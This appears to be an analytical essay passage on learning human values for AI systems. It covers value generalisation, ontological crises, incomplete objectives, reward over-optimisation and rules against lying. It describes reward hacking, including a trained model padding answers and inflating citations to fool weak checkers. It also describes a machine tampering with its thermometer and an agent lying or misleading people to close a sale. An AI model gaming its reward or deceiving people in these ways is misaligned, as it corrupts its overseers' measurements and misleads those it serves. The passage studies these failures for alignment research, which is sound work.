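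The simulation's conclusion is partly built into its setup, because tricks make people watch but are defined as doing them no good. The harmful recommenders also had a goal that conflicted with the users' interests, so the simulation shows only that knowledge of people's mistakes is dangerous in a system with the wrong goal. A machine designed to help Ruth could use what it knows about her memory to explain the two treatments to her, while one designed to sell longer appointments could use the same knowledge to add a gentle ending to each appointment.

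Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is better to learn values directly than to learn biases and deduce values from behaviour. But behaviour reflects both, and a learner that knows nothing about mistakes will count some of them as values. Developers could keep a learner from influencing anyone until it had learned both values and biases, but they would then need a way to tell when it had got the values right. Accurate predictions of behaviour would not be enough to show this.

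## Can recovered criteria guide a machine in situations people have not judged?

Even if a learner has correctly inferred a person's criteria and settled which of them to act on, its evidence still comes from what she has done, said or felt. But a machine can bring about many outcomes she has never encountered or thought about.

### From a flu jab to a scorpion

People's behaviour may not reveal what they want in situations they have never faced, which de Font-Reaulx calls the value generalisation problem. For example, he has never found a scorpion in his bedroom, so nothing he has done shows that he doesn't want one there. The problem grows with the machine's abilities. A machine that picks the next song only needs to know the listener's taste in songs, and Spotify infers that well by comparing listeners. But many preferences depend on circumstances that few other people share, and nobody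 has reacted to a technology that doesn't exist yet or a disaster that has never happened.

His answer is that people value many things for what they lead to, so a learner can work out some values from others. He doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin wants no scorpion in the bedroom either, because a scorpion threatens the cousin's health. He proposes a formula for the value of an outcome o:

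V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x).

Here r(o) is the worth of o in itself, and the sum runs over the outcomes x that o affects. Impact(o, x) is the value the person expects from x if o happens, minus the value she expects from x if o doesn't happen. Both expected values are based on her own beliefs about how likely things are.

De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu jab. Suppose she values having flu at −100 and staying well at 0, and thinks the jab cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss falls from 10 to 4, so the jab is worth 6 to her, or 5 if the needle counts as −1. If she were already immune, the jab would be worth −1. A learner that has inferred these values and probabilities can also calculate the value of a nasal spray that Miriam has never heard of. If the spray would cut her risk to 2%, it is worth 8. A learner that had only recorded a reward for being vaccinated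 would have mistaken a means for an end, and could not value the spray.

### Where the inference runs out

The example of Macron's cousin is an easy case because almost everyone dislikes scorpions in bedrooms. A learner could make the same prediction from how most people react, without any theory of why they react that way. A harder test would use outcomes that nobody has yet reacted to and that people will disagree about. De Font-Reaulx gives an argument and a formula, but no experiment of this kind.

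The formula also needs a value of r for anything that matters in itself. De Font-Reaulx lists fast cars, burgers, free speech, the survival of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem among the things people value, and he holds that this variety is reducible. But someone who wants tigers to survive in forests she will never visit seems to value that for its own sake, so adding up its effects on her would not give the right number. The same can be true of something new. Suppose a company offers to imitate a dead grandmother's voice. A learner might estimate the effects on a grandson's grief and sleep, but if the grandson would find the imitation wrong in itself, the learner may not be able to infer that from his other values.

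Terms in the sum can also overlap. If Miriam dreads flu partly because she would miss work, the −100 already includes the missed work, and a separate term for work would count it twice. The learner therefore has to account for how her reasons depend on one another.

De Font-Reaulx assumes that people's minds carry out these calculations and cites neuroscience in support, but the evidence is more divided than he suggests. Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain computes values on a common scale by default, and people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an organism's sense of good and bad comes from many mechanisms, which evolved at different times and respond to different contexts, so no single utility function could replace them. This would hardly matter for the scorpion, because fear, pain and concern for health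 all count against it. For a frightening but healthy treatment, however, the learner would have to know how fear trades off against health, and the rate might change from one setting to the next.

False beliefs cause a different problem. If Miriam thinks the jab raises her risk of flu to 12%, the formula gives it a value of −2 before counting the needle, although the true figures would give 6. De Font-Reaulx asks whether a machine should help a man to smoke if he wants to only because he thinks it harmless, and leaves the question open. A machine in an unfamiliar situation cannot avoid this question, because people have no beliefs about the effects of things they have never heard of. The machine must supply the probabilities, so it calculates what Miriam would want if she accepted them. She would probably be happy with that for a nasal spray, but might not be for a plan whose effects she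 would dispute.

### What is the criterion about?

All of this assumes that the learner knows what a person's values refer to. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one, a genocide is quietly taking place in a country he never thinks about. He would much prefer the world without it, but he probably wouldn't notice it in the pictures, so he would rank the two about equally.

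His preference is about what happens in the world, and the pictures are only evidence of that. In Wentworth's terms, human values are a function of latent variables, which are things in a person's model of the world that the person doesn't observe directly. To act on such a value, a machine has to find what corresponds to those variables in its own model, and sometimes nothing does. For example, a woman may want to avoid offending the spirits of her ancestors, but a machine whose model contains no spirits can't check whether they are offended. It could protect the graves, follow the family's customs or spare the woman's feelings, but her criterion doesn't determine which.

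*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) describes how a machine can meet this difficulty when it replaces its own model. In the paper's example, a machine that knows only classical physics aims to keep a space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all. The machine cannot plan until its goal has a clear meaning again. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the machine's ontology, its model of what exists, has changed.

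Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the machine's sensor readings, which mean the same under either model. But then the machine could succeed by tampering with the thermometer or, in Wentworth's case, by choosing better pictures.

### A corridor that grows

De Blanc proposes to translate a goal by comparing the structure of the old and new models. In his example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

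De Blanc's method looks for translations between the new cells and the old ones, in both directions, so that each model can stand in for the other. If the agent translates its position into the other model, takes a step there and translates back, the prediction should be nearly right. What the agent sees should also match in the two models. The program started from random translations and improved them step by step. The result was the best of ten runs.

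| Cell in the new corridor | Matching cell in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The value of a new cell is the average value of the old cells that match it, weighted by these probabilities. Only the right end had a value of 1 before, so now only the fifth cell, which is the new right end, has that value. The agent walks there, as most people would expect.

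Suppose instead that the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells. The same translation gives the new fourth cell a value of 1 and the middle cell a value of about 0.5. That is correct if the old third cell mattered because it was next to the right end. But if it mattered because it was two steps from the left end, the agent should stand in the middle cell. Comparing the two models can't show which reason is correct, because the models are identical in both cases. The agent would need to know why the cell was valuable, which is the kind of information de Font-Reaulx wants learners to record.

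De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and it requires the agent's senses and actions to stay the same. Translating between models is harder for a value learner because the old model is in a person's head, whereas De Blanc's agent can inspect both models. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

### What happens to the things a score leaves out

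Criteria that refer to the right things may still be incomplete. A learner that explained the flat-hunter's choices by light and distance alone would leave out rent. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out what happens when a machine optimises without limit for only some of the things a person cares about.

In their model, the world has several attributes, each with a minimum value, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. At the limit, more of one attribute means less of another. The machine has a score that rises with some attributes and does not depend on the others, and it keeps changing the world until the score is as high as it can go.

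They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. A machine that scores only revenue and engagement raises them together. When they reach 5, diversity and well-being have fallen to 5, and the total has risen to 20. But the machine continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at 0, which brings the total down to 14.1, lower than at the start.

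Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles in a final state, every ignored attribute is at its minimum. Their main theorem gives the condition under which the damage has no limit, which is that for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, the machine eventually brings utility down to u or below for any incomplete score and any u, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, the machine can avoid this with at least one incomplete score.

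An example with two attributes shows what the condition does. Let x be a factory's output and y the health of a river, with utility x + y. Both start at 0, and a state is possible only if e^x + e^y ≤ 2. Output can never exceed about 0.69, but it can get closer to that ceiling as the river gets worse, so a machine that maximizes only output drives y to its minimum. If the minimum is −100, the machine gives up 100 units of the river's health for about 0.69 units of output. If the constraint were x + y ≤ 0 instead, each extra unit of output would take one unit from the river, and utility could stay at 0. The compactness condition fails in this second case because the states with a utility of 0 extend without bound.

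The theorem also requires a score that always rises with the attributes it covers, so it does not apply to a machine whose score stops rising once output reaches 0.5.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. In the first, the machine keeps every unscored attribute exactly as it was. If its score otherwise matches the person's utility, any gain in the score is then a real gain for her. But the machine would have to avoid changing things that nobody has listed. In the second, the person regularly revises the score, each time naming the attributes that currently add most to her utility for the resources they use. This works if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with her reactions and does not stop her from revising the score. It also depends on her noticing what she has lost, which she would not do in Wentworth's example.

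### How much information would make a score safe?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a learned reward must reveal about a person's true reward before a highly capable machine can safely maximise it. They consider only rewards for outcomes. An untrained machine is useless but mostly harmless, they argue, because doing serious damage takes skill. A capable machine that maximises an arbitrary reward could do far worse. They set a safety threshold T somewhere between these two results and call anything below it catastrophic. They then prove that avoiding catastrophe requires

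information in bits ≥ D(T, q) / p.

Here q is slightly more than the average true value that results from maximising an arbitrary reward, and D measures how different T and q are as probabilities. p is the chance that a capable machine could bring about even the most attainable single outcome. A small p makes the bound large, because the reward has to specify good alternatives for whenever a given outcome is out of reach.

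If T is 0.5 and q is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the learned reward must contain at least 2.3 million bits about the true one. A comparison between two options supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far larger. They suggest that specifying one outcome of running a company's software might take terabytes, and that a plan for all contingencies might need millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem doesn't establish those numbers, so the size of the danger depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are.

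The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. An extended version groups outcomes of equal value, but still allows no connection between groups. De Font-Reaulx denies that values are unconnected in this way. If Miriam's dislike of flu largely determines what she would think of a new vaccine, the learner needs fewer bits than the bound implies. Marklund and colleagues leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

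They also prove that a suitable reward can do some good, however little information it contains, if designers limit how hard the machine optimises it. The risk therefore comes from optimising an imperfect reward very hard.

### Choosing plans by their ratings

A machine could use a recovered criterion to rate every plan it can generate and carry out the one with the highest rating. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, an essay from 2022, argues against building such a machine. Any evaluator makes errors, and a search for the highest rating favours plans that the evaluator overrates.

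Suppose an evaluator is roughly right about ordinary plans but wildly overrates one plan in a million. Someone choosing between three plans for the evening will almost never encounter an overrated one. A search through ten million random plans has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one, and it will then choose an overrated plan because those have the highest ratings.

The essay compares two ways a mother might get her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first he would behave the same in both cases. But as the boy who cares about ratings gets cleverer, he studies how his mother forms her judgements. He might find that she rates plans more highly if they keep him near the gym teacher, because she has a crush on the man. A wiser mother would make fewer such mistakes, but the boy would still look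 for them. The argument applies to machines whose goal is a high rating. It doesn't rule out using ratings to train a machine that ends up with a different goal.

In the discussion below the essay, one commenter objects that a machine that doesn't look for the best plan will lose to a competitor's machine that does. The essay's author replies that an exhaustive search is wasteful, because the machine would have to protect itself against traps the search turns up, and that a sensible planner thinks of a few plans and avoids those likely to mislead it. The commenter answers that people already plan like this, yet often fall for cults and crazy ideologies, and that a machine as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as one and could find just as many bad ideas. The author accepts this as some evidence that dangerous ideas are common, but doesn't think it answers the case against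 maximising ratings.

The mother may also fail to make her son care about exactly the right thing. She might try to teach him to value hard work but instead give him a taste for difficult courses, and he might take harder and harder ones while his grades fall. A value learner can likewise be wrong about a criterion, whether the machine treats it as a rating to maximise or as a motive of its own. The essay gives a good reason not to search without limit for whatever scores best on a recovered criterion, but it doesn't explain how to give a machine the right motive.

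### How far can a machine push a learned reward?

Researchers measure this problem by using a large reward model in place of the person, so that they know the "true" score of every answer. They train a smaller model on the large one's choices, then optimise a chatbot's answers for the smaller model's score. Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that as the chatbot's behaviour moves away from its original behaviour, the true score first rises with the square root of the distance, then levels off or falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this effect, called over-optimisation, persists across several training methods and when a system only selects among finished answers.

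Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the amount of data. Let M be the number of comparisons the reward model learned from, and K the distance from the original behaviour. In a simplified model, they prove that the improvement in true score is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true scores among possible answers and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit and may make the answers worse. More data raises it very slowly. If the achievable gain grows as √(log M), doubling what 1,000 comparisons allow would take 1,000⁴ of them, which is a trillion.

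The experiments by Aouad and colleagues fit this pattern. A model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. Each small model then selected the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192 answers to a question. For the smallest model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true score reached, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. The researchers have not yet tested the pattern with human judges, or with systems that train on the learned reward instead of using it to select answers.

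Collecting new judgements as the system changes helps. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of training on a small language model, each using a new reward model trained after gathering preferences about the language model's latest answers. Over-optimisation tended to decrease over the rounds, and results were much better when preferences from earlier rounds were kept. But the gains diminished after three rounds for most methods, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth for all of them.

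In all these studies, the "true" score itself comes from a model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports an experiment that used an exact checker instead. It scored every output while the researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model against deliberately weakened checkers. The model learned to satisfy one weak checker by padding its answers, and it inflated its citations as the researchers had predicted. In every replication, its true reward was lower than that of a model trained with the exact checker, and the difference was statistically significant in most. A second checker, also too lenient but built differently, did even more damage.

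Most of what people care about has no exact checker. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead compares the judge used in training with a panel of three leading AI models, and counts an answer as meeting a requirement only if all three judge that it does. The panel's members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. If the training judge's scores rise and the panel's don't, the system has probably learned to exploit the judge. But this comparison cannot reveal a mistake that the judge and the panel share, such as ignoring how many birds a plan would save.

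### When the rule is "I must not"

Some criteria are about a person's own acts, and it is unclear what they imply for a machine that acts on her behalf. Suppose Nadia never lies. She and two cousins are selling a boat, and her machine handles her messages. A buyer asks whether the boat has ever leaked, and it has. The machine has three options.

It can admit the leak. Each cousin will then lie to the buyer to rescue the sale, and the price will drop. It can tell the cousins, falsely, that the buyer has withdrawn, so that they stay quiet while it sells the boat cheaply to someone who doesn't ask. Or it can deny the leak, in which case both cousins will support the denial.

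| Option | Lies by the machine | Lies by anyone | Nadia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the leak | 0 | 2 | £2,000 |
| Mislead the cousins | 1 | 1 | £1,000 |
| Deny the leak | 1 | 3 | £5,000 |

If Nadia's rule means that the machine must not lie, it has to admit the leak. If the rule means that the machine should reduce lying by anyone, misleading the cousins is best, admitting the leak comes next and denying it is worst. If the rule applies only to Nadia, the machine can rank the options by money, so denying the leak is best and misleading the cousins is worst.

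Nadia's past behaviour fits all three readings, because until now she was the one speaking. Moral philosophers would call her rule agent-relative, since it gives each person a special concern with their own acts. Most people think Abe shouldn't break his promise even if doing so would stop others from breaking theirs. If Nadia feels the same about lying, she doesn't want the machine to lie even to prevent other people from lying.

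A learner could still accidentally adopt the goal of reducing all lies. As with the lawn, this would happen if it recorded that somebody lied but not who. The goal would be relatively harmless in a machine that sells boats, but a more powerful machine would have a reason to interfere in everyone's conversations, and it could lie freely as long as it prevented more lies than it told.

Applying the rule only to Nadia has the opposite fault, because she could hand a task to a machine and have it tell any number of lies for her without breaking the rule. The machine could likewise hand the task to another machine without breaking any rule against its own lying. Few people would accept this excuse from someone who sent an assistant to lie for her.

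So a ban on lying by the machine looks like the best default for this rule, even though it costs Nadia £3,000. The ban has to cover lies the machine gets others to tell. It also has to be a strict ban rather than a penalty, because even a large penalty on each lie would not stop the machine from lying once today to avoid telling two lies tomorrow. The machine also needs some option that breaks no rule, such as declining to answer.

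Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that score outcomes from what they call deontological objectives, which evaluate the machine's actions directly. Their theorem about catastrophe applies only to the first kind, but rules about actions cannot replace outcome objectives entirely. They point out that the great promise of very capable machines is to achieve things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer, and nobody could list the right actions for that in advance. A machine that pursues an outcome within a set of rules will also search for ways to reach it that the rules fail to exclude. If Nadia's machine is forbidden to lie but is still trying to get the £5,000, it may look for a true statement that leaves the buyer believing the boat is sound.

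The best default differs from rule to rule. A man who says "I must not drink" because he used to drink too much may be happy for his machine to order wine for his guests. A woman who says "I must not hit children" probably wants fewer people to hit them. She would welcome a machine's help with that, but would not want the machine to hit children either. A learner could look at what people ask of those who act for them, since people's own acts don't show this. If Nadia once told an estate agent to mention the damp in her flat, her rule probably covers those who speak on her behalf. If she has never delegated anything similar, the machine should ask her before it answers the buyer. The buyer also has an interest in the answer, so Nadia's permission may not be enough to make a lie acceptable.
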